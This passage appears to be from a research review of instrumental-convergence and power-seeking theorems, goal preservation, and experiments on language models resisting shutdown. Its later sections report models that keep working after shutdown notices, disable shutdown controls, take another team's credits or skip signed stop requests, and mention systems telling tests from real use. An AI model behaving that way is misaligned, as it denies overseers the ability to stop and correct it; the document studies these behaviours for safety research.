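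One independent reason to prefer a description is that it reflects what the agent can control. A computer that someone has switched off could be in countless physical states, but it can't choose among them. Suppose the agent's screen settles on one of the eight dark shades at random after "off". "Off" is then a single lottery, and if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "on" is best about 74% of the time, more often than with a single blank screen. The agent's lack of control over the shade supports treating ordinary shutdown as one option, without any assumption about which outcomes the agent values. This argument doesn't rule out Dreamland, where the agent keeps running and making choices, and it doesn't apply when an agent can choose in advance when, where or in what position to shut down.

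The training setup also provides evidence about whether to count two states separately. If the reward depends only on points scored, two states with the same score get the same reward, and a researcher can know this before asking anything about shutdown. But the reward may not describe what the trained system ends up caring about. A more direct test would be whether the system gives anything up to get one harmless state instead of another. If it never does, counting those states separately is hard to justify.

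Another approach is to look for conclusions that hold under many descriptions. Under Tarsney's simplest definition of power, which doesn't involve swapping outcomes, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers. Suppose the agent with a screen can also blank the screen after choosing "on". Then no goal about the final screen can make "off" strictly better. "On" is strictly better with probability 2/3, and otherwise the two are tied. If the blank screen comes in eight shades, and the agent can produce all of them after either choice, the probability that "on" is strictly better falls to 1/5, but "off" is still never better.

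Tarsney applies this reasoning to survival. An agent that survives could do nothing and produce the same results as if it had been shut off, so survival would offer every outcome that shutdown does and usually more. Tarsney calls this assumption "a modicum of idealization". It fails if the agent cares about its own choices, because staying on and doing nothing is then a different outcome from being off. It also fails if staying on has side effects that the agent can't avoid.

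Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options that meet this condition, because most actions rule out something that another action would allow. A broader definition, the counterpart of the swapping argument, requires only that one set of lotteries contain a relabeled copy of the other. It covers more choices, but Tarsney proves only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and shows that the two choices can be equally likely. This definition also depends on the list of outcomes, because the relabeling swaps items on the list. On Turner and colleagues' map, going left and going right lead to different rooms. Neither choice includes everything the other offers, so any comparison between them still depends on how the modeler divides the outcomes.

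## Power-seeking under different assumptions about likely goals

Changing the list of outcomes can change how many goals favor gaining power. Even with a fixed list, the result can depend on how likely we assume each goal is. Researchers who know nothing about an agent's goals often treat them as random, but they define "random" in different ways, and the definition affects the means that an agent with random goals tends to favor.

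### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests a list of means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects agents with many different goals to pursue: preserving themselves, preserving their goals, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Like Thorstad, Gallow asks which of these an agent would pursue, not just which would be useful.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible world a number for how much Sia desires it. We don't know these numbers, so Gallow treats them as random, under three conditions. All the worlds have the same average desirability. For each world, numbers above the average are as likely as numbers equally far below it. And how much Sia desires one world is independent of how much it desires any other. Sia then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Gallow calls a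 means convergent if the probability that Sia picks it from a menu of *n* options is even slightly above 1/*n*.

Between any two one-off options there is no bias, because Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Sia tends to favor options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages vary less than single numbers do. If the desirability of every world follows the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an option that leads to different worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has standard deviation

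σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

If Sia's utilities for different worlds are drawn independently with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of a certain result has standard deviation σ, and that of a coin flip between two worlds has about 0.71σ. Suppose Sia can choose one certain result or either of two coin flips, and the options share no worlds. Sia picks the certain result about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32% of the time. The certain result is also the most likely to be the worst of the three, so it has no advantage when the only alternative is one of the coin flips. The effect is limited, since Gallow proves that any one of three options has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

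Sia also favors choices that leave it more options later. Suppose it is offered five equally promising prizes, one per day, and must take exactly one, which ends the game. Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes require waiting. The bias appears whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides one step at a time by predicting what it will do later.

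The bias toward preserving desires works similarly. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and can change its desires today so that it will certainly choose *a*. Sia might care about the change itself, so there are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be its favorite, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

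### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

That calculation assumes that Sia uses its current desires to judge a future in which it has new ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent is irrational only if it neglects a goal while it has that goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she paints on the first day and doesn't press the button, she never neglects a goal she has, because by the second day she no longer has the goal.

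A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of the means to your goal, but make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it. The critic answered that the agent is irrational because it fails to take the necessary means, not because it later fails to achieve the goal.

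Another reader suggested that the dispute depends on what the agent maximizes. Let V₀ be the agent's present goal, Vₜ its goal at time *t*, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) rates the whole future by its present goal, so it usually has a reason to protect that goal. If it instead maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), it rates each moment by the goal it has then, so it would want to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

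The critic is right about agents that rate the future by their present goal, including Sia and the agents in the power-seeking theorems, but rating the future this way is a modeling choice. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that a superintelligent system might keep its goals for other reasons. The paper claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from giving up its goals.

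### Why survival, technology and resources drop off the list

Gallow finds no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list. Sia can't predict exactly what it would do with better technology or a better mind, so pursuing them may leave more to chance, which counts slightly against them. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may also make the future less predictable than ending its life.

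Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that favoring later choices is not the same as favoring survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin by playing. If Sia were equally likely to choose any plan, it would risk its life in the first round with probability 10/11. (The riskier plans leave more to chance, which would lower this figure.)

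The example works because the safe option removes all later choices, whereas usually shutdown is the option that removes them. For most of the means on the list, Gallow concludes that in *some* decisions a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. That is also true of preserving desires, which Gallow keeps on the list because a great many decisions favor it. By the same standard, survival might belong there too.

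A reader of a draft objected that none of Gallow's models included actions like developing technology. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove results about every model, not a particular one. But those results still depend on Gallow's conditions, and the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent matters a great deal for technology and resources.

Suppose the robot can fetch a weak tool, which lets it choose between two almost identical results, or a strong tool, which lets it choose between two very different ones. If all four results have independent utilities with the same distribution, the robot fetches each tool with probability 1/2. But if the two similar results always have the same utility, the weak tool in effect offers only one result, and the probability of fetching the strong tool rises to 2/3. The failure to find a bias toward technology therefore depends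 on assuming independence. Agents plausibly value similar worlds similarly, and replacing independence with this more plausible assumption restores some of the bias.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) also replies to Gallow, without using a distribution over goals. Clark argues that if achieving a goal takes time, an early shutdown makes success less likely by definition. Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The argument also covers only goals that require the agent to keep running, while Gallow's distribution includes goals that don't.

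### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes only that the distribution meets the three conditions described earlier, which Tarsney calls symmetry (under swaps of utilities between outcomes), regularity and non-uniformity. The distribution does not have to satisfy independence. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and distinguishes four ways in which position X can give an agent more power than position Y.

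| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | How likely a random agent is to choose X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Likelier than Y, but not certain |
| Interiority | X also leaves room around each of Y's lotteries to shift some probability between any two outcomes | Certain |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabeled copy of every lottery that Y offers, and more | At least as likely as Y |
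| Permuted interiority | X leaves the same room around a relabeled copy of each of Y's lotteries | Likelier than Y, but not certain |

Interiority gives the strongest result because any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can benefit from the extra options. Suppose Y gives the robot a one-third chance each of the library, the workshop and Off, while X lets it shift up to ten percentage points from any of these to any other. Unless the robot values all three equally, it can do better with X, and it would accept at least a small risk to get X. Tarsney notes that this is no longer certain if an agent can dislike seeking power for its own sake. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

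Interiority rarely applies to the shutdown examples. If Off guarantees one outcome, the others already have a probability of zero, which can't be lowered further, so at most inclusion applies.

Permuted inclusion, the broader definition from the previous section, can leave two choices equally likely, as an example from Tarsney shows. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power under this definition. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 still goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't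 change this because it helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree most directly about knowledge. For Tarsney, free information can never reduce an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore it. This includes improvements to the agent's thinking that help it learn more from evidence it already has. For Gallow, such improvements may count slightly against an option because their results are hard to predict.

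The difference comes partly from what counts as an outcome. Gallow works mainly with "grand world" decisions, in which each possible world includes the choice Sia made. Learning something and ignoring it is then a different world from never learning it, so one option's possible outcomes can never include all of another's. Tarsney lets two choices lead to the same outcome. Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions, since Sia might resent any time it spends away from calculating digits of π. That is a good reason to allow preferences about the choices themselves, but not to assume that they are typically as strong as preferences about everything else.

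### Easily pleased and hard-to-please agents

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two kinds of control over three outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving a 50/50 chance of the other two. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

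1. An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third. By eliminating the bad outcome, it gets 1. By boosting a good one, it gets 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. So it eliminates.
2. A hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others. By eliminating a bad outcome, it gets 1/2. By boosting the good one, it gets 3/5. So it boosts.
3. Suppose 99% of the probability goes to easily pleased agents, divided equally among the three possible bad outcomes, and we spread the last 1% evenly over all utility functions. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and a random agent almost always eliminates.
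4. If the 99% goes to hard-to-please agents instead, the conditions still hold, and a random agent almost always boosts.
5. A complete ranking has to place one position at least as high as the other. Whichever it places higher, one of these two distributions makes a random agent much less likely to choose it.

For other agents, eliminating is better whenever the utility of the middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the three utilities are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, this is true two-thirds of the time. Gallow's conditions would also favor eliminating for these outcomes, because they make easily pleased and hard-to-please agents equally likely. Tarsney's conditions allow almost all agents to be easily pleased, or almost all to be hard to please. So which kind of control counts as more power depends on the distribution of goals, even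 if we accept symmetry.

The main exception is near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can be better for any expected-utility maximizer. It would raise the hard-to-please agent's utility from 3/5 to 1, so that agent would accept up to a 40% risk of a worthless outcome to get it. The easily pleased agent already gets 1 by eliminating the bad outcome, so it would accept no risk.

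Absolute power may be impossible in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence will predict behavior better if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict little if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have limited control and pursuing power is risky and requires sacrifices. The prediction therefore depends on the choices an agent will face as well as on its goals.

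### Power over outcomes and power over people

None of these definitions of power mentions other people. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to benefit humanity or save the whales. To conclude that it would disempower people, we need to know its goals and what it would take to satisfy them.

Tarsney agrees that one agent's power in this sense does not always reduce another's. In one example, friends order a pizza together, and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power to get an outcome consists partly in the others' inability to prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

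Near-absolute power narrows this gap. If an agent could bring about almost any outcome regardless of what anyone else did, people who wanted a different outcome could do little to stop it. Even then, the agent might not use that power against them.

Gallow's biases give no clear answer in less extreme cases. Eliminating people might make the future more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them depends on how they respond, which is hard to predict. Eliminating them might also remove a threat to Sia's later choices, but a world with fewer other agents might give Sia fewer choices to make. Gallow adds that an action can be very unlikely even if Sia is biased toward it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

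### Goals an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's objection to permuting an agent's values applies to symmetry itself. On the map with two left rooms, two right rooms and a shutdown state, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each left room at 2, each right room at 1 and the other three states at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right rooms, it will go right instead. Rearranging the eight values every possible way produces 1,680 different goals. An agent that maximizes its average reward does better by avoiding shutdown under about 72% of them, better by shutting down under 19%, and equally well either way under the rest.

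But the agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from these percentages. Thorstad thinks they are most naturally read as a claim about luck, that the agent could easily have had one of the other goals, so many similar agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects that inference with an example. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and a different upbringing would not easily have reversed those values. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three-quarters of the ways to rearrange the values favor a crime, but that does not make Thorstad much more likely to have become a criminal.

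This is a strong objection to treating an orbit as a set of agents that training might easily have produced. It is weaker against Tarsney's use of symmetry, which represents an observer's ignorance. A dealer who always puts an ace on top of the deck could not easily have put another card there, but someone who knows nothing about the dealer should still give an ace a probability of 1/13. Similarly, an agent's values may be very stable even if we have no idea what they are.

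Thorstad's example is persuasive because we know a lot about how people come to value helping and robbing, but we also know something about how designers build AI systems. In an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad objected that theorems assuming almost nothing about designers show at most that designers need to use some judgment. Tarsney claims only that some power-seeking is the default for an agent whose goals we know nothing about, not that the goals of real systems will be random or nearly so. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of such tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Symmetry can justify that starting estimate, but evidence about how training shapes an agent's goals should change it.

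## Whether power-seeking results carry over to trained agents

Training shapes an agent's goals, so a theorem about arbitrary goals applies to a trained agent only with further assumptions about what training does. The simplest assumption is that the agent learns to pursue the reward its designers used. Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem suggests this assumption because it describes policies that are optimal for a reward function, but Turner has since rejected the assumption.

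### Reward and the goals that agents learn

In 2022, Turner argued that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its behavior, does not usually produce an agent that aims at reward. The argument concerned methods in which each reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. A policy optimal for button presses would seize the button, but the training has never reinforced computations aimed at seizing it.

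Turner says that the 2021 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's target, and does so "super strongly", and that the 2022 paper with Tadepalli makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. Turner has added disclaimers to the 2021 paper but still considers the theorems informative about agents that choose by comparing outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds they will get. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

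The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier raised a broader objection in an online exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that optimal policies differ in kind from skilled behavior and are not a simplified model of it, since an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation. Turner replied that a simple model is a reasonable starting point, and that we can rule out some behavior without predicting the rest. For example, Turner could not predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but could predict that Kasparov would not allow a checkmate in two moves. Turner also argued that if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

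Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. Part of the objection doesn't apply to Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which doesn't require optimality. But Ngo had also argued that the goals neural networks learn may be very different from the reward functions in the theorems. It might be much easier for training to produce agents that follow rules than agents that plan for outcomes. If so, almost any reward could produce an agent that doesn't seek power.

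### Goals that fit the training record

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent learns a goal, which may differ from its training reward, and that its behavior in training is optimal for that goal. The paper represents goals as reward functions. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior is optimal in the states it visited during training.

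In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, the goals compatible with the training rewards include both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. For example, a robot trained in one building might now be in the lobby of another, with no way back. It can switch itself off or go to one of several rooms and stay there. The rooms are recurrent states, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. Shutting down gives a reward only once, whereas the Off state in the earlier robot example gave one at every step.

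Suppose Off has a reward of 30 and one of the rooms has a reward of 2, with γ = 0.9. We can leave out the discount on the first step because it is the same for both.

1. Staying in the room counts for 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits, so it is worth 20. Off is worth 30, so the robot shuts down.
2. Now swap the two rewards. The room is worth 300 and Off is worth 2, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
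3. The same swap works for any goal that favors shutdown, provided that visits to the room count for more than 1. Off can beat the room only if its single reward is the larger of the two, and the swap moves that larger reward to a place where the robot can collect it repeatedly.
4. The robot never visited either state in training, so the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one did.
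5. With *n* such rooms, swapping Off's reward with each room's in turn gives *n* different goals that avoid shutdown.

At most 1/(*n* + 1) of each orbit therefore favors shutdown, as in Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability argument, but each orbit now contains only goals that fit the training. If all such goals are equally likely, the robot shuts down with probability at most 25% when there are three rooms and 1% when there are 99.

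The discount rate γ determines which rooms qualify. At γ = 0.9, a room qualifies even if reaching it takes the robot 21 more steps than reaching Off. At γ = 0.5, only rooms the robot can reach in its first step qualify.

Step 4 also assumes that the robot could not have walked to the new building during training. If it could have, leaving would have been the better choice under a goal that put a large enough reward there. The robot's behavior in the old building would then not have been optimal for that goal, so the goal would not be compatible.

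Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. This matters a great deal when Off pays only once. Suppose there are three rooms, the robot can reach each in one step, and all four rewards are independent and evenly spread over the same range. At γ = 0.9, the probability that shutdown is optimal is:

| Range of rewards | Off pays once | Off pays at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.025% | 25% |
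| −1 to 0 | 86% | 25% |

Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every choice equally if Off gives a reward at every step, but if Off gives a reward only once, the subtraction penalizes the robot for every step it keeps running. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an earlier model by Martin, Everitt and Hutter that uses this effect. The agent in that model receives negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero, so it tries to shut down immediately. By the robot test, the assumption that rewards are never negative is essential, because replacing it reverses the conclusion. Neither sign is obviously right for a learned goal, since designers use both rewards and penalties.

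### How much training constrains new situations

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, which implies that an agent learns nothing from training about states it has not visited. Thorstad imagines someone who has learned not to steal coming across an unattended albino snake, perhaps for the first time. That person will walk away, and adding options, such as using the snake to scare children, barely changes that. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, each added option can make walking away less likely.

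Thorstad argues that current AI systems resemble the person more than the model. They learn about general features such as theft and danger, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, it could learn that it should honor shutdown requests. Thorstad concedes that such systems can still fail in unfamiliar situations, and that it may be worth giving them more experience of shutdown requests in training. But making that case would require evidence about what training leaves out, which the theorem does not provide.

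Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among compatible goals as a simplifying assumption and ask for work that relaxes it. Their conclusion doesn't require the goals to be exactly equally likely. If training makes each goal that favors shutdown at most *w* times as likely as each of its *n* partners, the probability of shutdown is at most *w*/(*w* + *n*). With 99 rooms, the robot would shut down less than 10% of the time even if training made each goal that favors shutdown ten times as likely as each of its partners.

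This defense works only if the 99 rooms are 99 separate things to value. If the agent has learned to value rooms in general, swapping Off's reward with a single room's produces a goal that it would be very unlikely to learn. Dreamland has the same problem, because the count there included differences that few agents would care about.

A better defense is that generalization can also go wrong. The CoinRun agent did apply what it learned in training to a new situation, but it had learned to reach the end of the level. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks might treat a shutdown request as an obstacle, while one that has learned to obey its operators would stop. Both goals could produce the same behavior in training if no shutdown request ever interrupted a task. Thorstad is right that equal likelihood poorly describes how systems generalize, but Krakovna and Kramar's more modest point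 still holds, because good behavior in training doesn't by itself show which of these goals the agent has learned.

### When an agent keeps accepting shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar assume a complete break between training and the new situation. Gunter and colleagues start with an agent that shuts down and ask whether it still would after a small change to its environment.

For agents that are close to optimal, a map is defined as safe if every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most *N* steps on average. If a map is safe, it is proven that on any map similar enough to it, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value reaches shutdown in at most *N* + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

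"Similar" here refers to a bisimulation distance, which compares what an agent could earn and where it could go from two states:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [c_R × |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T × W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

R is the reward for taking action *a*, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and the weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The distance between two states is therefore defined in terms of itself, and it depends on everything the agent could do later. Two maps are close if every state on each has a close counterpart on the other.

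The condition about lookalike states is necessary. Gunter and colleagues add a "playing dead" state in which the agent can choose an action that gives it a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escape. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per step, the agent would stay for 1,000 steps on average before escaping. This change adds very little to the distance, but no nearly optimal policy ever reaches shutdown in the modified model, because every route that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the lookalike. The agent therefore can't shut down even if its goal favors it. The example proves that small distances don't guarantee safety, but not that agents would choose to play dead when real shutdown is available.

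Computing the distance also requires knowing the reward function the agent is pursuing. In CoinRun, we would need to know whether the agent values the coin or the end of the level before we could measure how much moving the coin changes its situation. The theorem therefore doesn't resolve the uncertainty about which goal in the training-compatible set the agent pursues.

Gunter and colleagues avoid that requirement in a second model, meant for language models, which leaves out rewards and takes the system's behavior as given. A state includes an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents its input, and an action is the next piece of text. The distance between two maps depends on how far the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities change. The main assumption is that moving an embedding slightly can change the system's output probabilities by only a limited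 amount.

For small enough changes, the probability of eventually reaching shutdown then falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of shutdown states

The number λ is close to 1 when the system takes a long time to reach shutdown. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by up to 11 percentage points. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change is useless because it exceeds 100 percentage points.

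This model gives some mathematical support to Thorstad's snake example, since it shows how similar inputs can lead to similar behavior. But the network has to represent the inputs similarly, even if a person would see them as similar in meaning. Gunter and colleagues expect more capable systems to get better at telling tests from real use, which would move the embeddings of the two further apart and weaken the guarantee. Under both theorems, an agent also counts as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and then stops, perhaps too late.

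### Shutdown experiments on language models

Experiments can test whether a trained system with a known task avoids being shut down before finishing it. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

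An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when it was told that the instruction applied even in the middle of a task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad points out that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that remained after an explicit instruction, and that the study used one kind of task, in which nobody could be seriously harmed.

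Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier version of the experiment, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. It used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would trigger the shutdown.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
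| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script instead of sabotaging it. The clearer instructions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear priorities explained the behavior better than a drive to survive. In its reasoning, the model often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, which makes the results harder to apply to real use.

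One critic replied that a model that avoids shutdown because it has problems left to solve is still showing instrumental convergence, even if a clear instruction can override the behavior. One of the researchers answered that a model could have a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the task at hand, or a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow tendency could explain all the results. The critic saw no real difference, since a model that applies the narrow reasoning to many tasks will avoid shutdown in many situations.

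The critic is right that the theorems don't require a drive to survive, but the difference between that drive and the narrow tendency matters for prediction. A model with only the narrow tendency has no incentive to resist once its task is over, and in the last condition none of the three models resisted.

Later experiments separate the usefulness of an action from other reasons for taking it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls, taking another team's money, and using an account with more computing power. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

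Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it but the official procedure worked. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Stressing how much was at stake made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that usefulness affects what the models do. In one task where the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't establish convergence across final goals, and some of the shortcuts are not standard examples of power-seeking.

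*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of situations by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions. It ran 63,000 trials on seven models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set.

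Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that set rose to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of this may be justified caution, since an unsigned request could come from an attacker. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. But doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, because 61% of the failures in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed the signature. Models often gave unfinished work as their reason. The rate on all three sets was lowest when the request said the team had canceled the task, which fits the narrow explanation.

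These low rates are evidence against applying the equal-likelihood assumption to current models. A coding agent has many ways to continue and only one way to stop, so if every goal compatible with its training were equally likely, it would rarely stop. The trials don't refute Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because coding work and written instructions resemble what the models saw in training. They do support Thorstad's claim that training carries over to new situations.

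None of these experiments measures how often training produces goals that favor avoiding shutdown. The models were working on tasks the researchers gave them, and Biyani and colleagues note that a system might resist shutdown more strongly to pursue a goal it acquired in training. They suggest testing models deliberately trained to have harmful goals. That would show how such goals affect a model's response to shutdown, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce them. To estimate that, researchers could train many agents the same way, without shutdown requests, and count how many avoid shutdown when they first get the chance. Even then, the trials would miss an agent that kept its operators from sending a shutdown request, because Biyani and colleagues' method would score it as fully compliant.

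## The shared assumption that agents maximize expected utility

Most of the theorems so far describe an agent that has a utility function and tries to maximize its expected value. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent need not succeed, but most of their decision rules still choose among options by expected utility. Anyone who applies these theorems to an advanced AI system needs a reason to think that it will have anything like a utility function. The usual reason is the coherence argument:

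1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility will sometimes make a dominated choice. This means that another course of action open to it would have been better in some respect it cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't make dominated choices.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents act as if they maximized expected utility.

### The axioms and a money pump

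An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The robot with three destinations illustrates each axiom.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | The robot can compare the library with the workshop |
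| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | If it ranks the workshop above the library and the library above Off, it ranks the workshop above Off |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both doesn't change that | If it prefers the workshop to the library, it prefers a coin flip between the workshop and Off to one between the library and Off |
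| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the gamble beats the library if the workshop's chance is above 1/2 |

The case for the axioms rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a cent to have pineapple instead. Someone then offers two free swaps, first pineapple for onion and then onion for mushroom. The diner accepts both and ends up with the original mushroom slice, one cent poorer. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would have prevented the loss.

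### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the argument's first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only links the axioms to expected utility and doesn't mention dominated choices. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

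The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. If money pumps worked for every axiom, they would support the premise as well as a theorem would, so Thornley's objection depends on whether those assumptions hold. Completeness is the most important case, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume it. Circular preferences like the diner's are exploitable even without that assumption, but an agent can avoid cycles and still have no utility function.

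### Options A, A-minus and B

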